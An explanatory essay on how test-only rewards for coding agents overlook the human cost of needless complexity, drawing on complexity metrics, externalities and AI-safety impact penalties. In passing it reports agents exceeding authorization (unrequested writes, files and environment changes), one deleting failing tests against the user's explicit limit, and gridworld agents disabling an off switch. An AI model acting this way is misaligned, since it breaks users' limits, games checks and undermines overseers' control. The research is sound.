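# Training coding agents to count the human cost of the complexity they add

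## Who pays for the complexity a coding agent adds?

A coding agent is a language model that completes tasks in a repository, which holds a software project's files and the history of changes to them. Someone gives the agent a request in ordinary language, such as a bug report. Over many steps, the agent searches the files, edits some of them, runs commands and reads the output. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor Research Team, 2026) describes this process as a series of actions. Each action calls one or more tools, and the next action can depend on their responses. The whole series is called a rollout, and its result is the final state of the repository.

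That result usually reaches people as a pull request, a proposed change that project members review before merging it into the shared code. The core of a pull request is the diff, the lines that the change adds and removes. Diff size is the number of those lines, so an altered line counts twice, once as a removal and once as an addition. Most projects also keep a test suite, a set of small programs that call the code with known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Tests take little compute and no human attention to run, so they are a convenient source of feedback for training.

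### How the reward works

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many of the tasks used to train coding agents come from real projects. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) describes a pipeline that takes a merged pull request, separates the fix from its tests, and restores the repository to its state before the fix. The fix can then serve as a reference patch, a known correct change, and the tests are used to score the model's attempts. The people who merged the original pull request would normally have read the code as well as run it, but the training task keeps only the tests and includes no equivalent of that review.

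Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CodeLift*, describe the usual scoring rule. Some of the hidden tests are fail-to-pass: they fail on the old code and pass once the requested change works. The others are pass-to-pass: they already pass, and they guard existing behaviour. For a final repository state *s* and *m* tests, let *o*ₜ(*s*) be 1 if test *t* passes and 0 if it fails. The reward is the product

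R(*s*) = *o*₁(*s*) × *o*₂(*s*) × … × *o*ₘ(*s*),

so a single failing test brings it to zero.

In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, the agent makes tens to hundreds of tool calls before the tests run, and its only reward is the test result, 1.0 or 0.0. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) instead sets the reward to the share of target checks that pass, or to zero if any pass-to-pass test fails. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, found that rewards based on running the code remain dominant. It lists readability among the competing goals that are hard to capture in a single reward.

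Cursor, the company behind Composer 2, is a partial exception. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report*, it also rewards succinct code and good coding style. It penalizes long rollouts too, but that penalty is based on the agent's tokens, tool calls and turns. These affect how long the user waits and have little to do with how long a later reader will need to understand the code.

### Two changes that pass the same tests

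Suppose a program reads its network port from a dictionary of settings and crashes when the settings contain no port. The task is to fall back on port 8080. The existing function has two lines:

```python
def get_port(config):
    return int(config["port"])
```

A pass-to-pass test checks that the text "9000" still gives the number 9000. A fail-to-pass test checks that empty settings give 8080. A short change satisfies both:

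```python
def get_port(config):
    return int(config.get("port", 8080))
```

So does a long one:

```python
def get_port(config):
    if config is None:
        return 8080
    if "port" in config:
        value = config["port"]
        if value is not None:
            if isinstance(value, str):
                return int(value.strip())
            else:
                return int(value)
        else:
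            return 8080
    else:
        return 8080
```

Suppose also that the rest of the program always passes a dictionary and never stores an empty value under "port". Then both checks for None are unnecessary. The separate branch for text is also unnecessary, because Python's int() accepts both text and numbers and ignores spaces around the digits. The default value appears three times and the conversion twice. This is over-editing, which means changing more code than a correct fix requires.

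| | Short change | Long change |
|---|---|---|
| Diff size (lines added plus removed) | 2 | 14 |
| Cyclomatic complexity of the function | 1 | 5 |
| Cognitive complexity of the function | 0 | 10 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of independent paths through a piece of code. McCabe (1976), in *A Complexity Measure*, defined it on a graph whose *n* nodes are blocks of straight-line code and whose *e* edges are the possible jumps between them. For a single function, the value is *e* − *n* + 2. McCabe also showed that this equals the number of conditions plus one, with two conditions joined by "and" counted as two. The short change contains no conditions and scores 1, while the long change contains four and scores 5.

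McCabe wanted something better than a limit on length, because a 50-line program made of 25 consecutive if-statements can have as many as 33.5 million distinct paths from start to finish. He suggests a complexity limit of 10 per module, which he calls "reasonable, but not magical". He gives little evidence that the measure corresponds to real problems in code. His main example is 24 Fortran subroutines that a project had identified as troublesome. Their ranking by complexity was close to the project's own ranking by reliability.

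Cognitive complexity is a later score, meant to reflect how hard code is to follow. *Cognitive Complexity* (Campbell, 2021), a white paper from the code-analysis company SonarSource, sets out the rules. Each break in the top-to-bottom flow, such as an if, an else or a loop, adds one point. An if or a loop nested inside another such structure adds a further point for each level of nesting. In the long change, the two outer ifs add 1 point each, the if one level down adds 2, the innermost if adds 3, and the three elses add 1 each, for a total of 10.

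Two functions with the same cyclomatic complexity can have very different cognitive complexity. Campbell compares a function that adds up prime numbers in nested loops with one that uses a list of cases to return a word for a number. Both have a cyclomatic complexity of 4, but the first has a cognitive complexity of 7 and the second has 1. Most programmers would agree that the first is harder to understand. The white paper relies on such agreement and reports no experiment that timed people reading code.

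Training reinforces both versions of get_port equally. Suppose an agent attempts the task four times, and one attempt produces the short change, one produces the long change and two fail a test. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Xu and colleagues turn rewards into updates by comparing each attempt's reward with the average reward of the others. The short and long changes therefore both get 1 − (1 + 0 + 0)/3 = 2/3.

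A pass/fail reward therefore neither penalises needless code nor directly rewards it. It may still encourage slightly more code, because the agent cannot see the hidden tests and an extra check might satisfy one of them, with no penalty unless it breaks something. The survey *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026) also hypothesises that agents lean towards more code because it takes little effort to produce, and towards local fixes because redesigning a whole program uses many tokens. Measurement is needed to establish whether agents over-build in practice.

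### Debt that someone else repays

Programmers use the term technical debt for extra future work caused by a change that meets today's need. The term comes from a comparison in *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (Cunningham, 1992), which likens shipping first-draft code to borrowing money. It speeds up development if the team soon repays the loan with a rewrite. Until then, every minute spent on "not-quite-right code" counts as interest, and if the debt grows too large, the interest can take up everyone's time.

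The team on Cunningham's project was small, and each member knew at least the outline of the whole program, so the people who took a shortcut later had to deal with its consequences themselves. This gave them a reason to be careful about taking shortcuts.

An agent in training has no such reason. Its episode, one attempt from prompt to score, ends once it has submitted its change and the tests have run. Nobody reviews the change, and no later task builds on it. The reward therefore doesn't reflect the work that the long version of get_port would create for its readers over the next five years. That work is the downstream human cost of the change, meaning the time and mental effort people later spend reviewing, understanding, fixing and extending it.

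Economists call an effect on people not directly involved in a transaction an externality when the price leaves it out (Helbling, 2010, *What Are Externalities?*). The standard example is a factory that pays for its fuel and labour but not for the harm its smoke does to the neighbours. Because the factory's private cost is lower than the cost to society, it produces too much. *AI Slop and the Software Commons* (Baltes, Cheong and Treude, 2026) applies the term to AI-generated contributions, which take little effort to make and a lot to check. It treats qualified reviewers' time as a shared resource that each contributor has an incentive to overuse.

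In training, the reward takes the place of the price in this analogy, because an agent has no money to spend or lose. Any harm that the reward leaves out has no influence on what the agent learns, just as smoke that the factory doesn't pay for has no influence on its accounts.

Helbling describes two classic remedies, the first of which carries over to coding agents better than the second. In 1920 Arthur Pigou proposed taxing polluters by the amount of harm they cause. The counterpart would be a reward term that subtracts something for added complexity. As with Pigou's tax, the difficulty is that someone has to estimate the harm. Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that the parties can sometimes bargain their way to a good outcome, provided that property rights are clear, transaction costs are low and neither side knows more than the other. A reviewer who refuses an oversized pull request is bargaining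 in roughly this sense. But a person who will maintain the code in three years can't take part in that bargaining, and during training no one bargains with the agent at all.

### The reviewer, the maintainer and the person on call

The added complexity first takes up the reviewer's time. For get_port, the reviewer has to read 14 changed lines where two would do, and work out that five paths lead to only two outcomes, the configured port or 8080. In open-source projects, reviewers are often volunteers. Baltes and colleagues cite one team that faced 30 pull requests a day with six reviewers, though their material came from online threads where developers used the phrase "AI slop", so it over-represents people with complaints. Review also displaces other work. *AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu and Poonacha K., 2025) found that after the arrival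 of GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant, core developers of open-source projects reviewed 6.5% more code and produced 19% less original code.

The later maintainer has extra work whenever the code has to change. If the project moves its default port to 9090, the short version needs one edit and the long version needs three. Someone who misses one of the three leaves a function that returns different values depending on how the port is missing. This extra work is much less certain than the reviewer's. It recurs for years in a frequently changed part of a program and never comes up in a script that the team throws away next week, and a reviewer often cannot tell which will happen.

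The added complexity also burdens whoever must understand the system when it fails. Suppose a later bug makes the settings loader return None. The short version stops at once with an error that points to get_port, while the long version starts on port 8080 without an error, so whoever investigates the outage finds a program that looks healthy but is listening on the wrong port. Baltes and colleagues give similar examples, such as an inserted delay that hides a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on which of two operations finishes first.

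Diff size roughly indicates how much work the reviewer has to do, and the two complexity scores give some indication of the maintainer's work. None of them captures this last kind of harm well. A check that hides a fault raises the complexity scores exactly as much as a check that prevents one. The first check in the long version could be worth having in a program where callers do pass None.

A developer who works alone with an agent fills all three roles, reviewing its changes, maintaining them and getting up at night when they fail. The person who asked for the code then also does the extra work its complexity creates, and can weigh that work against the time saved. The reward used to train the agent still doesn't account for it.

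### Shore's arithmetic

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs* (May 2026), the software consultant James Shore used illustrative numbers to show how much work falls to maintainers. In his model, each month spent writing code leads to 10 days of upkeep over the following year and 5 days every year after that, for as long as the code exists. Upkeep includes fixing bugs, cleaning up code and updating the outside libraries a program depends on, but not new features or enhancements.

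This upkeep adds up quickly. A team that had written code full-time for twelve months would spend 12 × 10/12 = 10 days on upkeep in the thirteenth, close to half of its working days. In the model, the share is nearer to a third, because upkeep has already taken some of the time for writing code. New work falls below half of the team's time after 31 months, or after 10 months if upkeep is twice as heavy and 68 months if it is half as heavy.

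Now the team adopts an agent that multiplies its output by *q* and its upkeep per unit of output by *c*. Each new month of work then brings *q* × *c* times as much upkeep as before. If output doubles, this upkeep doubles even when upkeep per unit is unchanged, and quadruples if upkeep per unit also doubles. The load stays the same only if *c* = 1/*q*, so an agent that doubles output has to halve the upkeep of each unit of code.

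The multiplier applies only to new code, so the team's total maintenance work rises gradually over months. In Shore's simulation, the team starts using the agent in month 36. If the agent doubles both the team's output and the maintenance each unit of code needs, productivity returns to its earlier level after about five months and then falls below that of a team that never used the agent. If output doubles but maintenance per unit stays the same, the gain lasts 19 months. Giving up the agent does not undo the damage, because the team loses the extra speed but still has to maintain the extra code.

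The figures also imply a ceiling on how much code a team can maintain. If a team has about 250 working days a year and each month's worth of code takes 5 of those days to maintain, the team has no time left for new work once it has about 50 months' worth. A faster agent brings the team to that ceiling sooner but doesn't change it, whereas code that is harder to maintain lowers it, to about 25 months' worth if upkeep doubles. In the model, needless complexity lowers the ceiling by raising *c*.

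Shore's graphs show productivity at a given date, though, not the total delivered. When the productivity of the team with the agent drops below that of the team without it, the team with the agent has still shipped more software overall. Even on Shore's numbers, using the agent could be worthwhile for a company that needs a product early.

Shore is open about most of the model's assumptions. The upkeep figures are Shore's guess at what 50 developers might say, not survey results, and Shore holds that the argument does not depend on the exact values. The model assumes that upkeep grows in strict proportion to output, and that the team has a fixed size, does all of its upkeep and never retires code. Shore concedes that real teams leave bugs unfixed, hire more people or start again from scratch. Shore also calls the doubling of unit upkeep an extreme example, and bases the claim that agents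 do raise maintenance costs on general reading, not measurements.

The most important assumption is that the agent speeds up writing code but not maintaining it. If the agent also halved the time each repair takes, the factor of 2 in the unchanged-upkeep case would fall back to 1, even though the code would be no easier to maintain. Shore mentions this possibility near the end of the essay, as one of the "other levers" in the model, and leaves readers to try it in the spreadsheet.

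## Can added complexity be treated as a side effect?

A penalty for added complexity needs a measure of the harm, and AI safety researchers have worked on a general version of this problem for a decade. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in the way. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can penalize broken vases, but the robot could also short out a socket or damage a wall, and nobody can list every such accident in advance.

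If a reward covers only one aspect of a large environment, the agent is indifferent to the rest and may cause major disruption there for a tiny gain on the task. The pass/fail reward for get_port has this problem.

In this literature, a side effect is a change to the world that the task did not require. Amodei and colleagues hoped for one general remedy because side effects are similar across tasks. For example, a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. Software has similar overlap, since a duplicated default value causes the same trouble in a web server as in a game. Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be bad on average, because people have often arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. This is less convincing for software, because many repositories are already in a poor state and some disturbances improve them.

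### Reward minus penalty

The usual answer is an impact penalty, a term subtracted from the agent's reward in proportion to its side effects. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the total reward for an action as

*r*(*s*, *a*) − *β* × *d*(*s*′; *b*)

Here *r*(*s*, *a*) is the task reward for taking action *a* in state *s*, and *s*′ is the state that follows. The penalty measures side effects by the size *d* of the deviation from a baseline state *b*, and *β* is the penalty's weight. With a suitable *β*, an agent still breaks eggs to make an omelette, because the reward for the omelette is large, but it walks around a vase, because breaking the vase would save only a few seconds.

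*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) concludes that the baseline, the deviation measure and the weight are all difficult to choose in practice. Using the state at the start of the task, a seemingly natural baseline, causes problems as soon as anything else in the environment can change. Krakovna and colleagues showed this in a gridworld, a small game in which an agent moves between squares. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a customer while the agent walks to a goal. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state cannot be restored. Under two of the three deviation measures they tried, agents with this baseline took the dish off the belt.

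Comparing against the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing avoids that problem, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it creates a different one. In another gridworld, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a moving belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for the rest of the episode. Several versions of the agent collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

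A stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, solved both problems. It needs a forecast to catch delayed effects, and its results still depend on how "doing nothing" is defined. If a driver on a winding road does nothing at any moment, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car never counts as a side effect because the crash would have spilled it anyway.

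### Counting lost options

A simple deviation measure checks only whether the agent could still return to the baseline state. It gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred, so an agent that has to break one has no reason to spare the rest. Krakovna and colleagues propose relative reachability instead:

*d*(*s*; *b*) = (1/*N*) × Σₓ max(*R*(*b*; *x*) − *R*(*s*; *x*), 0)

*N* is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every state *x*. *R*(*s*; *x*) is the reachability of *x* from *s*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when the route is shorter. In a world without chance events, it equals *γ*ⁿ, where *n* is the number of steps on the shortest route and *γ* is a discount factor, usually just below 1. With *γ* = 0.99, a state ten steps away has a reachability of 0.90, and an unreachable state has a reachability of 0. Taking the maximum with 0 discards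 any gains, so *d* is the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline.

One test of relative reachability used a gridworld where the agent has to push a box aside. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays stuck, while a slightly longer one leaves it movable. The agent cannot restore the exact starting position in either case, so the simple measure penalized both routes equally, and the agent took the short one. With relative reachability, it took the longer one. When relative reachability was combined with the stepwise baseline, the agent also avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi and vase gridworlds.

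Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, use goals in place of states. Their method, attainable utility preservation, gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, each representing something that it might have to pursue later. The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × PENALTY(*s*, *a*) / SCALE(*s*)

where

PENALTY(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

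SCALE(*s*) = Σᵢ *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)

*R* is the task reward, *λ* is the weight of the penalty and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total discounted reward the agent could collect under auxiliary function *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then acted as well as possible. Dividing by SCALE expresses the change as a share of what the agent could have collected after waiting one step.

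The vertical bars mean that gains count as well as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an agent that disables its own off switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it from doing so. They tried the method in five gridworlds, with 30 randomly generated auxiliary functions. An agent with a perfect model of its environment got the best outcome in all five, while a version that counted only losses disabled the off switch. Five random functions were enough to make the agent avoid side effects.

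In a follow-up paper, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, start from the reason side effects matter, which is that someone may want another task done in the same place afterwards. They add a bonus for leaving such tasks feasible:

bonus(*s*) = *β* × *D*(*s*) × Σᵢ *F*(*i*) × *V*ᵢ(*s*)

*F*(*i*) is the probability that the next task is *i*. *V*ᵢ(*s*) is the value of starting that task from *s* and carrying it out optimally, which is again *γ*ⁿ if the goal is *n* steps away. *D*(*s*) is 1 if the current task has ended and 1 − *γ* if it has not, and *β* weights future tasks relative to the current one.

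On its own, this bonus gives the agent a reason to take the sushi before someone eats it, since eating it would make any future task involving the dish impossible. The paper therefore compares *s* with the state *b* that a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, would have reached by then. In a world without chance events, it replaces *V*ᵢ(*s*) with the smaller of *V*ᵢ(*s*) and *V*ᵢ(*b*). The agent then earns nothing for saving a task that would have become impossible anyway, and its incentives are the same as with relative reachability.

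With the baseline, an exact version of the method caused no side effects or interference in four gridworlds. One was a puzzle in which an ordinary agent pushed two boxes into positions they could not be recovered from. On a larger puzzle with three boxes, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and a neural network approximation still caused about one side effect per episode, compared with three for an ordinary agent.

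### Counting what other people lose

All of these measures concern what the agent itself could do later, but the downstream human cost of a patch falls on people with different abilities. Amodei and colleagues had already noted that side effects are a proxy for externalities: "If everyone likes a side effect, there's no need to avoid it."

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, build on that remark. In their basic setting, one agent finishes its task and others then act in the same environment. If the first agent finishes in state *s*, its reward for the last step is

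*α*₁ × *r*₁ + *γ* × *α*₂ × Σ *P*(*V*) × *V*(*s*)

Here *r*₁ is the agent's own task reward. Each *V* is a guess about who comes next and what they want, and *V*(*s*) is the future reward they can expect if they start from *s*. *P*(*V*) is the probability of that guess, and the sum is over all the guesses. The "caring coefficients" *α*₁ and *α*₂ set how much weight goes to the agent's own reward and to other people's expected future reward, respectively.

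They tested the idea in a gridworld workshop where two agents each have to build a box but there is only one key. In a version where both agents act at the same time, the first agent kept the key when *α*₂ was 0. It scored −24, and the other agent, unable to finish, scored −123. With *α*₂ just above 0.01, the first agent returned the key on its way out, which lowered its own score by one point and raised the other agent's to −33. With *α*₂ above 1, it let the other agent go first. This shifted eight points from the first agent to the other and left the total unchanged.

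The basic formula rewards the agent for helping as well as for avoiding harm. A variant replaces *V*(*s*) with the smaller of *V*(*s*) and *V*(*s*₀), where *s*₀ is the starting state, so harm reduces the reward but help does not increase it. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that agents in the real world rarely act neatly one after another, and that they have no method for getting a realistic set of guesses about other people's goals.

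*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) applies a related idea to code generation. It trains an assistant to increase the user's ability to influence what happens next, without needing to know what the user intends. This objective covers only the person currently working with the assistant, so training would have to account separately for someone who maintains the code years later.

### From gridworlds to repositories

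The parts of the theory have fairly direct counterparts in software.

| In the theory | In a repository |
|---|---|
| State | The files after the agent's change |
| Task reward | The result of the hidden tests |
| Future task or auxiliary goal | A plausible later change, such as moving the default port to 9090 |
| Other agent | The maintainer |
| Value of a state for a future task | The maintainer's chance of finishing that change in a set time |
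| Baseline | The untouched repository, or a reference patch |

The translation also shows how complexity can count as a side effect. When a robot breaks a vase while moving a box, the vase is a separate object from the box. Needless complexity often sits in the same lines as the requested feature, so nobody can point to a separate damaged object. A measure based on lost options does not need one, because it counts damage wherever a later change becomes harder.

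Reachability needs some adjustment for code. Hardly any state of a repository is out of reach, because version control keeps earlier states and editing can turn any text into any other. Discounting by the number of steps helps only a little, because the formula assumes the best possible route, and someone who already knows that route through tangled code can type the right lines quickly. Much of a maintainer's work is finding out which lines those are. The value should therefore reflect what a person of ordinary skill can do in limited time. The "Be Considerate" reward allows this, because its value functions can belong to agents who have different abilities and do not act optimally.

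Random auxiliary goals are also unsuitable, because a random target state for a repository would be meaningless text. They worked in grids with a handful of movable objects. Turner and colleagues speculate that a small sample of "somewhat task-relevant" auxiliary rewards would be enough in environments that the agent can only partly observe. Krakovna and colleagues propose learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback. For software, the project's history could also supply these tasks, since a bug fix from two years ago has been followed by two years of real changes.

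The experiments in all four papers used gridworlds, where a designer can easily see whether the vase is broken. They show which incentives a given formula creates, and those findings should hold for any environment with the same structure. They provide no evidence that anyone can estimate a maintainer's prospects well enough to train an agent on those estimates.

### Three patches for one feature

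Suppose a program shows monthly sales on a web page, and the request is for a button that downloads the figures as a spreadsheet. Three patches pass the tests:

- The reference patch puts the download in a function of its own.
- A tangled patch mixes the download into the code that draws the page.
- A refactoring, meaning a change to the structure of code that preserves its behaviour, first separates the sales figures from the page and then adds the download.

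Three later changes seem equally likely: rewording the page's headings, letting users choose dates for the download, and adding a PDF version. The table gives invented probabilities that a maintainer finishes each change within an hour. Its last two columns compare each patch with the reference patch.

| Patch | Headings | Dates | PDF | Average loss | Average absolute change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
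| Reference | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Tangled | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.233 | 0.233 |
| Refactoring | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.167 |

The tangled patch leaves the headings as easy to change as before, but it lowers the other two chances by 0.3 and 0.4. The average loss is (0 + 0.3 + 0.4)/3 = 0.233.

The refactoring raises the chances of the three changes by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. Its penalty is zero under a decrease-only measure, like relative reachability, and 0.167 under an absolute-value measure, like attainable utility preservation. Under the absolute-value measure, a refactoring that made all three changes certain would get a penalty of 0.267, which is more than the tangled patch gets. The off-switch argument for absolute values does not apply, because the gain goes to the maintainer and gives the agent no extra power. A reviewer could still object to an unrequested refactoring because it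 makes the diff longer. A penalty can include that extra reading time directly, without treating easier maintenance as harm.

The basic "Be Considerate" reward would instead be higher for the refactoring, since the average chance rises from 0.733 to 0.9. That could encourage agents to reorganize code whenever someone asks for a button. The decrease-only measure falls between the two, neither penalizing nor rewarding an agent for leaving the code better than the reference patch would.

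Suppose a passing patch earns a reward of 1 and *β* is 0.5. The tangled patch then earns 1 − 0.5 × 0.233 = 0.883. Suppose also that, of four attempts, one matches the reference patch, one is tangled, and two fail and earn 0. If we subtract the average of the other three rewards from each attempt's reward, as Xu and colleagues do, the reference-like attempt gets 1 − 0.883/3 = 0.706 and the tangled one gets 0.883 − 1/3 = 0.55. Without the penalty, both would get 0.667. The penalty therefore makes training reinforce the tangled patch less strongly, but training still reinforces it.

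The weight *β* has an upper limit. If the penalty is larger than the reward for passing, an agent does better by failing and leaving the code alone. Turner and colleagues saw the equivalent in their gridworlds, where agents with *λ* above 1 never ended an episode by reaching the goal. An average loss of probability cannot exceed 1, so with any *β* below 1, every passing patch scores higher than a failed attempt with zero reward.

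The choice of later changes also matters. If six in ten future changes involve the headings, three the dates and one the PDF version, the tangled patch loses only 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.13.

### Why doing nothing is a poor baseline

During a training episode nobody else edits the repository, so the starting state and the result of doing nothing are the same program, one without a download button. Suppose a maintainer of that program would have a 0.8 chance of successfully making the first of the three later changes and a 0.2 chance for each of the other two, because those would first require building a download.

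The tangled patch leaves the maintainer with chances of 0.4 and 0.3, both above the baseline of 0.2, so a measure that counts only decreases gives it no penalty. An absolute-value measure does worse. It gives the reference patch a penalty of 0.333, the refactoring 0.5 and the tangled patch only 0.1, because a good implementation changes the maintainer's chances more than a bad one does.

Doing nothing is also the wrong baseline for code that the feature merely touches. A large feature makes the surrounding code somewhat harder to change even when an expert writes it, and this baseline penalizes the agent for that unavoidable difficulty. Comparing each step with doing nothing has the winding-road problem. If the agent stops halfway through renaming a function, the program is broken, so the comparison only makes sense once the change is complete.

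A reference patch removes most of these difficulties, because it contains the feature and whatever complexity a competent developer thought it needed. Amodei and colleagues had suggested something similar, replacing the passive baseline with a "known safe (e.g. low side effect) but suboptimal policy" and improving from there. A reference patch does depart from the later theory of Krakovna and colleagues, who want the baseline to represent what happens by default, independently of the task, and explicitly not an effective way to reach a goal. But it makes the penalty measure how much worse the agent's change is than a human's, which is closer to the meaning of needless complexity. Training tasks built from merged pull requests already come with such patches. Users' new requests do not, but the penalty only has to be calculated during training.

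Developers' reference patches can also contain unnecessary code. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, removed blocks of changed code one at a time and reran the tests. For 33% of the blocks in developers' patches, the tests still passed. When the study also checked for changes in behaviour, only 3% of the blocks counted as unnecessary, so most of the others affected behaviour that the tests didn't cover. But this stricter check treats the developer's patch as correct, which probably favours developers.

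Their method suggests a baseline that needs no unique reference patch, which is the agent's own final code with one block removed. This comparison can find code that serves no tested purpose, but it cannot detect necessary code that is needlessly hard to follow. For example, the long version of get_port is one continuous block, and removing it brings back the original crash, so the method would count all of it as needed.

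A comparison based on later changes can find that kind of excess without requiring the agent to copy the reference line by line. But if the original developer was in a hurry and left a mess, an agent can add just as much without penalty. And if the later changes come from the project's history, people wrote them to fit the reference patch, which may disadvantage a different but equally good design.

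### Permission and cost

An agent can also go beyond what the user allowed, and researchers have begun to measure this separately from task success. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) introduces SABench, a benchmark of 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. Each task comes with a list of permitted writes, meaning actions that change something. The benchmark calls any other write collateral damage:

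*CD* = *W* \ (*A*ₑ ∪ *A*ᵢ)

*W* is the set of writes the agent made. *A*ₑ contains the writes the user authorized, and *A*ᵢ contains a few bookkeeping actions, such as marking an email as read after answering it. The backslash means "except those in".

Across 11 models, 89.2% of runs achieved the goal, but 15.2% of all runs and 12.8% of successful runs caused collateral damage. Much of the damage came from ambiguous requests, where the model should have asked a question first. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorized write. In one task, the user asked for a reply to a customer's complaint, and four of the 11 models also commented on a linked support ticket.

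That comment may have been useful, but SABench measures whether an agent stayed within its authorization, not how much harm a write did. The boundary is sometimes unclear. When three people judged 106 possible writes, there was no clear majority for or against 28 of them.

For coding agents, the paper suggests rules about which files and paths an agent may change. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with 7,400 programming tasks. It counts unrequested files, edits to unrelated files and unnecessary changes to the computing environment, such as installing packages. On the function-writing tasks, Claude Code with the Claude Sonnet 4.5 model missed the objective in only 1% of cases, but it created unrequested files in 4.7% and changed the environment unnecessarily in 9.8%. These tasks let the agent write the function body in any way, so a needlessly complicated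 body does not count as a violation.

Whether an edit is permitted therefore doesn't determine whether it makes later work harder. If the user lets the agent edit the sales page, the tangled patch is authorized but still makes later work harder. The refactoring makes later work easier, but it breaks a rule if it moves code into a file that the user had placed off limits. Some edits are harder to classify. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a fix to a date parser and forbids changes outside it. The agent also reformats the parser's file and renames three helper functions, which the audit labels as expansion of scope. It also deletes two failing tests elsewhere, which breaks the user's explicit limit.

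The remedies also differ. In a SABench experiment with three models, an instruction to stop and ask before risky writes cut collateral damage by 52% to 71%, although the share of completed tasks fell by 13 to 17 percentage points. Asking for permission works less well against complexity. A user who wants a download button would presumably agree to an edit of the sales page, and that agreement would cover both the tangled patch and the reference patch.

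## Do agents add more complexity than the task needs?

Some of the complexity in a change comes from the request. A program that has to read three file formats needs code for all three. The rest comes from the author's choices, which range from over-editing a single function to picking a poor structure for the whole program. In the long version of get_port, for example, all four conditions were the author's choice. Real tasks are rarely that clear, because nobody knows the simplest correct solution. A high complexity score is therefore weak evidence of over-building without a comparison, such as the code that the same agent writes under different instructions.

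### Building on their own code

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) has agents write programs in stages. It contains 36 problems with a total of 196 checkpoints. At the first checkpoint, the agent gets a specification and an empty folder. At each later one, it gets a new specification and its earlier code but not the earlier conversation, so it has to work from the code as a new colleague would. The specifications cover only what the program must accept and output. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures, and it never sees the tests.

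In one problem, the agent has to build a tool that searches source code. At the first checkpoint, the tool only has to find exact text and simple text patterns in Python files. The second checkpoint adds JavaScript and C++, the third searches based on code structure, the fourth automatic fixes, and the fifth Go, Rust and Java. An agent that starts by writing Python-specific logic into every function will have to rewrite much of it at the second checkpoint and again at the fifth.

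Orlanski and colleagues had 15 models write Python programs, with a prompt that asked for little more than meeting the specification. OpenAI's GPT 5.5 did best, passing every test, old and new, at 14.8% of checkpoints, and no model completed a whole problem. The tests of core features were easier, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 passed those at 67.3% of checkpoints.

### Measuring where complexity collects

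The benchmark's first quality measure, erosion, is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function *f* has a mass,

mass(*f*) = CC(*f*) × √SLOC(*f*)

where CC is its cyclomatic complexity and SLOC its number of source lines. Erosion is the mass of all functions with a complexity above 10, divided by the mass of all functions.

A program might have one function with complexity 16 and 100 lines, and ten functions with complexity 3 and 16 lines each. The large function has a mass of 16 × √100 = 160. The small ones have a mass of 3 × √16 = 12 each, or 120 together. Erosion is the large function's share of the total mass, 160/(160 + 120) = 0.57.

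Now suppose a new feature needs nine more conditions, and the agent can choose where to put them. If it puts them all in the large function, that function grows to complexity 25 and 144 lines, its mass becomes 25 × 12 = 300, and erosion rises to 300/420 = 0.71. If it writes three new functions of complexity 4 and 16 lines each, together they add a mass of 48, and erosion falls to 160/328 = 0.49.

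Erosion does not capture needless code in small functions, and adding such code can even improve the score. The long version of get_port has 14 lines and a complexity of 5, so its mass is 5 × √14 = 18.7. Adding it to the original program lowers erosion from 0.571 to 0.536, while adding the short version lowers it only to 0.569.

The second measure, verbosity, catches some of this:

verbosity = (lines that match a wasteful pattern or duplicate other code) / (all lines)

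Orlanski and colleagues wrote 137 rules for detecting wasteful patterns, such as naming a value that the code uses only once. They based the rules partly on verbose code they had observed and on complaints on social media, and they aimed them at the waste that agents produce. The rules may therefore miss waste that is more typical of code written by people.

### Agents compared with 473 human projects

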